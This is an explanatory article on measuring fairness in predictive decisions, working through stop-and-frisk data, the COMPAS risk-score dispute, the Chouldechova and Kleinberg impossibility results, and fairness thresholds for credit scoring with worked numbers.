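| | Weapon found | No weapon found | Stops with less than a 1% chance of a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 2.5% | 97.5% | 49% |
| Hispanic people | 3.6% | 96.4% | 34% |
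| White people | 11% | 89% | 19% |

Goel and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if officers had made only the stops most likely to find a weapon. The top 6% would have recovered half of the weapons, and the top 58% would have recovered 90%. The stops least likely to find a weapon fell disproportionately on Black and Hispanic people, so dropping those stops would also have made the racial mix less unequal. Unlike in the college example, better predictions would have reduced the gap in selection rates.

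### The people whom officers let pass

The share of stops that produced no weapon is a false discovery rate, because its denominator is the number of people stopped. Zafar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that false positive rates were higher for Black people than for white people. Under their definitions, a false positive rate is the number of unarmed people stopped divided by the number of all unarmed people. It cannot be calculated from the stop records, which omit unarmed people who were not stopped.

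Suppose that 10,000 people from one group walk through a neighborhood, and officers stop 200 of them and find weapons on ten. The false discovery rate is 95%. The false negative rate is zero if nobody else was armed and 90% if officers missed another 90 armed people, but the stop records would be the same in both cases.

Selective labels are also a problem here, and a worse one than in hiring, because officers file no form about the people they don't stop, while an employer can at least count the applicants it rejected.

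With a count of those people, an auditor could easily estimate the false positive rate. In the example, it is about 1.9% whether ten people or 100 were armed, close to the 2% of the group whom officers stopped. When hardly anyone is armed, the false positive rate is nearly the same as the selection rate because almost everyone is an actual negative. An auditor therefore needs the same count to compare false positive rates as to test for disparate impact.

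Selective labels also limit what a classifier can learn from these data. Goel and colleagues trained their model only on people whom officers had already chosen to stop, so it might be wrong about everyone else. They proposed using it as a second check after an officer had decided in the usual way to stop someone. The officer would go ahead only if the estimated chance of a weapon was high enough.

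### When success rates mislead

The outcome test compares how often searches succeed in each group. The economist Gary Becker proposed the test for lending. He argued that if a bank applies the same standard to everyone, borrowers from each group should repay equally often, even if one group is less creditworthy overall. In policing, a lower success rate for searches of Black people would suggest that officers search them on weaker evidence.

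Part of the gap between the 2.5% success rate for Black people and the 11% rate for white people comes from where officers made the stops. They stopped people on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, especially in public housing, and most residents of those areas were Black or Hispanic. The success rate for white people was 4.5 times the rate for Black people across the city, but on average twice as high within the same precinct and type of location.

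Goel and colleagues then used the model to estimate what the success rate of 178,742 stops of Black people would have been if each person had been white and the stop otherwise the same. The estimate was 3.8%, compared with the actual 2.5%. They concluded that officers probably did discriminate, though in some places location mattered more than race. In public housing, the success rate for Black people was 1%. The estimate was 1.3% if the same people had been white, and 2% if they had been Black but stopped on the street.

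These adjusted figures are still averages, which can mislead. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and every Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, even though officers apply the same standard to both.

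Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Officers' standard of suspicion determines whether they search a borderline person, but the success rate is an average over everyone they search, including people far above the borderline. Equalizing the success rates in the example would require about a third of the white drivers searched to have only a 1% chance of carrying anything.

The outcome test can also miss discrimination. Suppose officers search white drivers only when the search has at least a 30% chance of success, but search Black drivers when the chance is at least 10%. All the white drivers above their threshold have a 40% chance. Half of the Black drivers above theirs have a 20% chance, and half have a 60% chance. Searches of both groups succeed 40% of the time, even though officers search Black drivers with a 20% chance and would not search white drivers with the same chance.

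Simoiu and colleagues proposed the threshold test to estimate the standards directly. They assume that an officer judges each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches if it exceeds a threshold, which may differ by race and police department. They model risk for each racial group in each department as a distribution with an average and a spread. The search rate is the share of the distribution above the threshold, and the success rate is the average risk of the people above it.

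Those two observed rates cannot determine three unknowns: the average, the spread and the threshold. Simoiu and colleagues show that the same search and success rates can arise whether officers are stricter with one group or with the other. They therefore assume that each risk distribution combines one component for race and another for the department. With three racial groups and 100 departments, this reduces the unknowns from 900 to 504, which 600 observed rates can more plausibly determine.

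They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality does distort the outcome test's results in practice. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) extended the approach to stops across the United States. The test is a clear improvement, but its results depend on the assumption that racial differences in risk follow the same pattern in every department. It also requires a search rate, which traffic records provide because police log drivers they stop but do not search. The decision to stop a pedestrian has no equivalent rate, because nobody records the people officers did not stop.

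The doubts about the outcome test do not affect the finding that 43% of weapon stops had less than a 1% chance of turning up a weapon, because that finding does not compare groups. It raises the question of whether officers had reasonable suspicion for those stops.

The racial comparison is harder to settle. In *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program*, Coviello and Persico (2013) concluded that officers were not biased against African Americans, because stops of white people were less productive. That conclusion depends largely on what counts as productive. A high arrest rate among white people could mean that officers need stronger evidence to stop them, or that officers arrest them too readily.

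The pattern has also changed since the court ruling. In *Twentieth Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024), Mylan Denerstein, the court's monitor, examined later searches in similar circumstances. Denerstein found that searches of Black people produced weapons less often than searches of white and other people from 2013 to 2017 and significantly more often in 2018 and 2021, with no substantive difference in 2022. Infra-marginality makes these figures as hard to interpret as the earlier ones.

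A stop that finds nothing can still be lawful, because the officer needs only reasonable suspicion. Denerstein (2026), in *Thirty-Second Report*, reviewed 405 stops from the last quarter of 2025 and judged 91% of them lawful, along with 76% of the frisks and 75% of the searches. Only 38% of the lawful stops ended in an arrest, compared with 5% of the unlawful ones. An auditor could use lawfulness as the label instead of whether the officer found a weapon, but people disagree about which stops are lawful. Denerstein's team judged 9% of the stops unlawful, while the officers' own supervisors judged only 2% unlawful.

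### Choosing a comparison population

The impact test requires a selection rate, and therefore a population to compare the stops with, but it doesn't require knowing who was armed. The NYPD recorded 26,405 stops in 2025, 4% more than in 2024 and almost three times as many as in 2021, according to Red Hook Star-Revue's *A year of data reveals continuing racial disparities in NYPD encounters*. According to the NYCLU's compilation, about 60% of the people officers stopped in 2024 were Black, 31% were Latino and 6% were white.

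Residents are the usual comparison. In 2022 police recorded 5.2 stops per 1,000 Black residents and 0.4 per 1,000 residents who were neither Black nor Hispanic, a ratio of about 13. Denerstein's 2024 report also contains data by census block group, a small neighborhood unit, which allow other comparisons for 2021 and 2022 combined:

| Stops compared with | Black people | White, Asian and other people | Ratio |
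|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 residents | 7.3 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 victims of reported crime | 58 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 arrests | 85 | 79 | 1.1 |

The disparity almost disappears when stops are compared with arrests, and Denerstein concluded that stops were about as unequal as arrests. But the data behind that conclusion are inconsistent. The neighborhood figures imply about 4,600 stops of white, Asian and other people, while the citywide table for the same two years lists only 2,848. The citywide stop counts give about 80 stops per 1,000 arrests for Black people and 49 for the others, a ratio of 1.6.

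Police also decide whom to arrest, and some arrests result from stops. If officers stop too many Black people, they will probably arrest more of them too, which makes the number of stops look more reasonable. Data on crime victims do not have this problem, but a victim's race is a poor guide to the offender's.

Crime reports can also show whether officers simply go where crime is. Denerstein adjusted for borough, year, neighborhood disadvantage and the previous month's reported crime. This reduced the expected number of stops of Black people by 26% and of white, Asian and other people by about 2.5%. Most of the difference remained, although the model was not good at predicting stops in any particular place.

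Auditors have a legal reason not to use the race of crime suspects as a benchmark for stops. The *Floyd* court found that the city had targeted racial groups for stops based on local suspect data, and called this a form of indirect racial profiling. An auditor who compared the race of people stopped with the race of suspects would treat that policy as neutral. The comparison is also a poor fit for a practice that mostly affects innocent people. In 2011, 88% of stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

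Officers choose whom to stop from the people they see on the street, so passers-by would be the most natural comparison group. Residents can be a poor substitute. In four Manhattan block groups with relatively little poverty, police made more than 40 stops of Black people where Denerstein's model predicted fewer than ten. In two of these block groups, fewer than 10% of residents were Black. Officers there may have singled out Black people, or many Black people may have come to the area to work or shop.

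Measuring stops against passers-by instead of residents could change the result a great deal. Suppose 50 of a neighborhood's 1,000 residents are Black, and police make 60 stops, 40 of them of Black people. Per resident, the Black stop rate is 38 times the rate for everyone else. If 10,000 people pass through and 2,000 of them are Black, the Black stop rate per passer-by is eight times the rate for everyone else, which is still a large disparity.

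Denerstein's analysis had no such count. Simoiu and colleagues list substitutes that researchers have found for studying traffic stops, but these rely on records that have no equivalent for pedestrians. Some researchers estimate who is on the road from the drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes. Others compare stops in daylight with stops after dark, when officers can less easily see a driver's race.

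The number of stops is uncertain too, because officers do not report them all. The NYPD Monitor estimates that they failed to report more than 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18%. Denerstein's team found 38 unreported stops in an audit of body-camera videos from 2022, and their racial mix was similar to that of reported stops. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Stop-and-Frisk Attorneys Respond to Monitor’s Flawed and Misleading Report* that officers are less likely to switch on their cameras when a stop is legally questionable. If so, an audit of videos would miss many of the legally questionable stops.

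## COMPAS risk scores in Broward County

A court that scores every defendant has scores for the ones it releases, whereas the police keep no record of the people they do not stop. An auditor can wait two years, look up which released defendants have a new arrest, and calculate every error rate. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, did this for COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and started the best-known dispute about fairness tests for classifiers.

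COMPAS is software that the company Northpointe sells to courts and prisons. It uses a defendant's answers to 137 questions, mostly about criminal history and behavior, to produce risk scores from 1 to 10. Race is not an input. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial.

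### What ProPublica found

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. The label was a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. The reporters treated any medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

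For 7,214 people they had two years of follow-up. These are the counts for Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The positive class here is a burden, so a false positive is a defendant with a medium or high score and no new arrest. The counts give these rates:

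| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |
| Overall misclassification rate | 36% | 33% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. When only high scores count as positive, the false positive rates are lower, at 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them is larger.

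COMPAS also fails the impact test, and by more than the difference in base rates explains. A perfect predictor would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, a gap of 12 percentage points. An imperfect classifier with equalized odds would have a smaller gap. The gap for COMPAS is 24 points. It flagged 273 more Black defendants than were arrested again, and 112 fewer white defendants than were arrested again.

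Differences in criminal history and age account for part of this disparity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge reduced the odds ratio to 1.7.

### What a score means for each group

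Northpointe replied that its predictions were equally good for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. A classifier has predictive parity when this share, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in every group. According to ProPublica, the company said the inaccurate predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge who sees a score does not yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, so cannot tell which error rate applies.

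Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also objected, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be biased. They tested the scores for calibration, which means that a given score implies the same chance of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s

COMPAS roughly meets this condition. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

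Calibration applies to each score separately, while predictive parity applies to everyone above a cutoff, so a calibrated score can fail predictive parity if one group has a larger share of 9s and 10s among its flagged members. Predictive parity is equivalent to equal false discovery rates, so Northpointe and ProPublica were both using versions of the mistreatment test, with different denominators.

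Neither reply settles whether COMPAS is fair, partly because the answer depends on which groups are compared. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men, so a high score overstated the risk for women.

An official can also easily discriminate on purpose while keeping scores calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who detains anyone with at least a 30% chance of reoffending, in a place where 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. Each score matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it, yet the official detains the Black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants.

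### Chouldechova's identity

ProPublica and Northpointe had each calculated their own measure correctly. Chouldechova showed why the results had to conflict.

Take a group with base rate p. The share of the group that is both flagged and rearrested is p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. These people make up a fraction PPV of everyone flagged, so the people wrongly flagged are

p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

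as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate (FNR), their false positive rates are proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate of reoffending. If PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, the false positive rate is about 0.42 for a group with a base rate of 51% and about 0.26 for a group with a base rate of 39%. This difference is most of the gap ProPublica reported, and it arises even though the classifier flags the same share of reoffenders in each group and the same share of flagged people reoffend.

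The identity justifies only part of the gap in false positive rates. COMPAS missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones, which widened the gap. A different cutoff or score could have distributed the errors differently.

Chouldechova considers a court that keeps positive predictive value (PPV) at 59% in both groups and lowers the Black false positive rate to the white rate. It would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let PPV differ, for example by using a separate cutoff for each race. Even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates.

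When error rates are equal, the same flag can imply different risks for Black and white defendants. Suppose a score has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, with the Broward base rates. A flagged Black defendant then has a 68% chance of rearrest, and a flagged white defendant has a 56% chance. A judge who wants to detain anyone with at least a 60% chance would detain the flagged Black defendants and release the flagged white ones. Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, prove that unless base rates are equal or the available data allow perfect prediction, a classifier with equal error rates can give a rational judge a reason to treat the groups differently.

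### The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues

Chouldechova's identity applies to a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% belong to the positive class, and likewise for every other score.
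- **Balance for the negative class:** people who will not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group.

A risk score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let m₁ be the average score of people who will reoffend and m₀ the average score of people who will not. The balance conditions make m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

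p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

which rearranges to

m₀/(1 − m₁) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be too. The only exception is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, where the division is undefined and every prediction is certain and correct.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any risk scores, including a judge's estimates made without software. It does not determine which condition to drop. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, would drop equal false positive rates, on philosophical grounds.

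### Training a classifier to equalize its errors

Zafar and colleagues accepted that no classifier could satisfy every measure and tried to equalize false positive and false negative rates on the Broward data. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and draws a boundary between the people it predicts will reoffend and those it predicts will not.

The obvious approach is to find the most accurate boundary for which the error rates differ by no more than a small amount. This is hard to compute, because an error rate changes in jumps as the boundary passes one person after another. Zafar and colleagues replaced the error rates with a quantity that changes continuously. For false positives, the method works like this:

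1. Code the label y as 1 for a new arrest and −1 for none, and the group z as 0 or 1. Let d be a person's distance from the boundary, positive on the side where the classifier predicts a new arrest.
2. Give each person the value g = min(0, (1 − y)/2 × y × d). This is zero for everyone with a new arrest and for everyone the classifier correctly rates low risk. For a person wrongly flagged it is −d, so a worse mistake has a larger negative value.
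3. Calculate the covariance between group and mistakes, which is the average of (z − z̄) × g over all N people, where z̄ is the average of z. If wrongful flags are concentrated in one group, the covariance is far from zero.
4. Train the classifier again to fit the data as well as possible while keeping the covariance between −c and c. A smaller c requires more equal mistakes.

A developer can equalize false negative rates by replacing (1 − y)/2 with (1 + y)/2, and can impose both constraints together. The solver is fast but may not find the best boundary.

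The method needs each person's group only during training, so the finished classifier can make predictions without it. In the Broward test, however, Zafar and colleagues included race as a feature. The results therefore do not show how well the method would perform under a ban on disparate treatment.

The experiment used data on 5,278 Black and white defendants, half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. The features were age, sex, race, number of prior offenses and the degree of the charge. Without a fairness constraint, the classifier's accuracy was 0.668. Its false positive rate was 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 0.31 for Black defendants and 0.61 for white defendants. This model had far fewer inputs than COMPAS but produced the same pattern of errors.

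The table compares their method with that of Hardt and colleagues, which sets separate thresholds for each group after training. Each gap is the Black rate minus the white rate.

| Method | Constraint | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Zafar and colleagues | False positives | 0.660 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| Zafar and colleagues | False negatives | 0.662 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
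| Zafar and colleagues | Both | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Hardt and colleagues | False positives | 0.659 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Hardt and colleagues | False negatives | 0.653 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Hardt and colleagues | Both | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

With both constraints, the covariance method made about 18 more mistakes among the 2,639 people in the test half. It removed most of the false positive gap but left about a third of the false negative gap. The method of Hardt and colleagues nearly closed both gaps but made about 61 more mistakes. A simple baseline, which retrained the classifier with heavier penalties for errors on the worse-off group, did slightly better here than the covariance method. With both constraints, it had an accuracy of 0.660, a false positive gap of 0.01 and a false negative gap of −0.09. The baseline was much less reliable on artificial data.

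Zafar and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the small dataset. The formula may also contribute, because it averages mistakes over everyone in a group, including people who were rearrested and so could not have been false positives. In these data, 61% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants had no new arrest. Even with a covariance of zero, the average mistake among people with no new arrest could therefore be about 28% larger for Black defendants.

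### What equal error rates cost

Accuracy treats a wrongful detention and a missed violent crime as equally bad, so a loss of one or two points may matter more than it seems. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the effect on crime instead. Using data on 3,377 Broward defendants, they trained their own risk model, without race as an input, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then looked for the rule that would prevent as much violent crime as possible while detaining 30% of defendants.

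That rule is a single risk threshold for everyone. If a court detains someone less risky than a person it releases, it can prevent more crime by swapping them. Equalizing selection rates or false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each race, which rules out some of these swaps. The estimates below are averages over 100 random splits of the data, and the increase in crime is relative to the single threshold.

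| Requirement | Detainees below the single threshold | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

In these data, satisfying the impact test has only a slightly larger downside than satisfying the mistreatment test. Ignoring both tests also has a downside, since under the single threshold the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no violent rearrest, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

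Corbett-Davies and colleagues favor the single threshold, though they say the right policy is unclear. They argue that a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard, while separate thresholds would release some Black defendants and detain equally risky white ones. American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to separate thresholds. They add that, because of infra-marginality, false positive rates can differ under the same threshold even when two groups have the same average risk.

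The amount of harm depends on how the court uses the score. A court could collect better data, detain fewer people of every race, or supervise high-risk defendants in the community instead of jailing them. Supervision would leave the error rates unchanged but make each error less harmful.

### Rearrest as a label

All these figures depend on arrest records, but courts care whether a person commits another crime. Police fail to identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest must have reoffended. If police catch reoffenders from one group more often than from another, a comparison of error rates can mislead.

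Suppose 50 of 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 40 of the reoffenders in group A and 30 in group B. A classifier that flags exactly the 50 reoffenders in each group predicts reoffending perfectly. But its false positive rate measured against arrests is 17% in group A (10 of 60) and 29% in group B (20 of 70), so it fails the mistreatment test. A classifier that predicts arrests perfectly passes the test but misses 10 reoffenders in group A and 20 in group B.

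The evidence of unequal policing is strongest for drugs. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures showing that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Black and white people are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, yet police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often.

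The evidence on violent crime is disputed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offenses matched victims' reports and people's own accounts of their offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite other studies that account for neighborhood and economic conditions and do not find that Black people commit more violent crime. These findings can both be true, because a difference in offending can exist overall and disappear after adjusting for poverty. Arrest records can therefore be a reasonably accurate measure of who offended even if poverty explains the difference.

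Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that critics overstate how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier fairer. A constraint that makes predictions of rearrest less accurate may not make predictions of reoffending less accurate, they say, because it may correct for biased arrests. They also found that an ordinary model can magnify a disparity in its data. In the original data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a COMPAS score of 6 or more. A logistic regression trained on those data rated Black defendants high risk 2.66 times as often as others.

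The argument is right about what the cost estimates measure, but it does not show that the true cost is zero. In the example with groups A and B, equal selection rates bring the classifier closer to the truth. But the arrest records would be the same if 40 people in group A and 30 in group B had reoffended and police had caught them all, and equal selection rates would then cause mistakes. Only data on unreported and unsolved crime could distinguish the two cases, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. The cost estimates of Corbett-Davies and colleagues also concern arrests for violent crimes, where the case for bias in the label is weaker than for drug arrests.

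It is hard to tell from their own experiment what is lost by equalizing high-risk ratings. They adjusted a model until it rated Black defendants and others high risk at nearly equal rates, then checked it against rearrests. If a low-risk rating is the positive class, as it appears to be in this part of the article, wrongful high-risk ratings fell from 90 to 3, while the number of people rated low risk who were later rearrested rose from 231 to 421. The drop to 3 suggests that the adjusted model rated hardly anyone high risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues held the number of detainees fixed, so the two experiments measure different things.

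The Broward label also contains a simpler error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that ProPublica applied its two-year cutoff to people with no new arrest but not to people with one. The dataset therefore includes too many reoffenders, and correcting it lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the error rates, which are ProPublica's preferred measures. The false positive rate has no reoffenders in its denominator, and the false negative rate stays about the same because the extra reoffenders include both flagged and unflagged people. But if both rates stay the same, Northpointe's preferred measure, PPV, falls from 61% to about 52% for all defendants.

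### The case for looking at detention rates

Chouldechova sets statistical parity aside. She considers it suitable for hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers, but "a difficult criterion to motivate" for predicting recidivism. Few people would want a court to detain low-risk defendants from one group just to match the detention rate of another. In her title, "disparate impact" refers to the harsher penalties that result from unequal error rates, not to a lack of statistical parity. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* also counts equal error rates, along with statistical parity, as disparate impact metrics.

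A court can still have good reason to compare detention rates without trying to equalize them, mainly because rearrest labels may be unreliable. If heavy policing inflates one group's rearrest rate, a score can reproduce that inflation and still have equal error rates across groups, but comparing detention rates would reveal a large gap.

Error rates also leave out the harm of detaining a true positive, because they count that detention as a success. The detained person is still awaiting trial and may lose a job or leave children without a parent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that detaining a sole caretaker does more social harm. When a policy detains 40% of one group and 18% of another, the first group bears much more of this harm, even if every prediction is right.

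As in employment law, a gap in detention rates can then be a reason to ask the court for a justification and to look for an alternative. Community supervision could be an acceptable alternative. It would reduce detention in both groups without changing the risk scores, so an audit of the scores' error rates would not show the improvement.

Such an audit has to use judges' decisions, because judges do not simply follow scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe research on a Kentucky law that made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. Before the law, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely than others to stay in jail before trial. The gap later shrank and then reversed, partly because release rates outside rural areas fell from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016. In Virginia, judges changed their sentences when they first received risk scores but relied on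 the scores less over time.

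## Credit scores and lending

A lender can check its predictions much as a court can, by waiting to see what happens. Repayment is also a better label than rearrest, because it is close to what the lender wants to know and does not depend on the police. There is therefore a strong case for using the disparate mistreatment test in lending. There is also a case for the disparate impact test, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and because biased loan officers may have made the decisions in its old records.

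A credit score summarizes a person's record of borrowing, and a higher score means a better chance of repayment. The positive class here is the people who repay. A false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false positive is a borrower who defaults. A default costs the lender money and also hurts the borrower, so a favorable decision can harm the person who receives it, which rarely happens in hiring.

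### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose that a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that we know who would repay.

| Score | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Middle | 18 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Low | 6 | 31 | 16 | 51 |

The lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it needs at least 80% of the borrowers at a given score to repay. If it uses one threshold for everyone, it approves only applicants with high scores, who make up 40% of group A and 15% of group B. These approval rates fail the impact test. The threshold also fails equal opportunity, because 60% of the people in group A who would repay get a loan, compared with 30% in group B.

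Hardt and colleagues keep the score unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. If the lender keeps its threshold in group A and lowers it in group B to include middle scores, it lends to 60% of the applicants in each group who would repay. It then approves 40% of group A and 33% of group B, a ratio of 0.83.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy. With these thresholds, 10% of the people in group A who would default get a loan, compared with 15% in group B. No threshold in group A approves 60% of the repayers and 15% of the defaulters. The lender can match those rates only by making worse decisions, for example by approving a random two-thirds of the group A applicants with high or middle scores. It then lends to 36 people who repay, as before, but to six who default instead of four.

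The general method has three steps:

1. For each group, plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The result is called a ROC curve, and a higher curve means that the score predicts better for that group.
2. For equal opportunity, choose a true positive rate, find the threshold that gives this rate in each group, and calculate the lender's profit. Repeat for other rates and keep the most profitable.
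3. For equalized odds, choose a point that lies on or below every group's curve. A group whose curve passes above the point needs two thresholds. The lender approves everyone above the higher one and a random share of the people between the two.

A lender that satisfies equalized odds cannot predict repayment better for any group than it does for the group it predicts worst. The lender can enforce equalized odds using only each person's score, group and outcome, so it can apply the method to a score that it bought and cannot retrain.

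### The FICO case study

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had collected for a report to Congress. The scores run from 300 to 850. Hardt and colleagues call them FICO scores, after the best-known American brand, although they came from the credit bureau TransUnion. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. The label was default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months.

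Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 18% of people at that score defaulted on some account. The study therefore assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, which means a default loses about 4.6 times as much as a good loan earns. It then found the most profitable score thresholds under five policies.

| Policy | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
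|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| One threshold | The score at which 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people who do not default | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters, and also among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates among all people | 69.8% |

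Using a single threshold for all races barely reduced the lender's profit, but creditworthy Black people (those who would not default) were much less likely to qualify than creditworthy white or Asian people. Under demographic parity, creditworthy Black people were more likely to qualify than creditworthy people from other groups.

Equal opportunity reduced profit by 7.2% of the maximum, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. Equalized odds cost lenders a lot of profit because the scores were most accurate for white people, the majority. Equal opportunity lets a lender use that extra accuracy to turn away white defaulters, but equalized odds requires it to approve them as often as defaulters in the groups with the least accurate scores.

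These profits are simulated and depend on which defaults the label counts. A person at the 620 cutoff had an 18% chance of defaulting on some account but about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader label, default on any account, because more defaults make the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see. The order of the policies is more informative than the percentages, and another lender's costs would change both the thresholds and the profits.

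### The creditworthy applicant's complaint

Equal opportunity compares how often a lender refuses applicants from different groups who would have repaid. A refused applicant who would have repaid can fairly ask for this comparison. The test does not restrict how often the lender approves people who will default, and few of them would have grounds to complain if refused.

Hardt and colleagues point out that equal opportunity also shifts the burden of poor predictions about a small group from its members to the lender. The lender has to approve the group's creditworthy members at the same rate as creditworthy applicants from other groups. If it cannot use its score to tell them apart from people who will default, it also approves many defaulters and loses money on their loans.

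Wrongful refusals can harm one group more than another even when their rates are equal. Ramnarayan points out that a refusal does more damage to a poor applicant than to a rich one, to whom an extra dollar matters less. He proposes equalized financial impact, which weights each wrongful refusal by its effect on the applicant and equalizes the weighted total across groups. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, refusing someone who earns $30,000 does twice as much harm as refusing someone who earns $60,000. A group with half the income of another would then need half the other group's false negative rate. The idea is sensible, but a lender would have to estimate how much a loan is worth to people at each income, which surely depends on what the loan is for.

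American law is a bigger obstacle. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. A lender that approves Black applicants at 580 and white applicants at 620 treats two people with the same score differently because of race, which is disparate treatment even if it equalizes error rates. The law therefore rules out separate cutoffs, which are the most profitable way to equalize those rates and the reason equal opportunity appears to cost lenders little in the FICO study.

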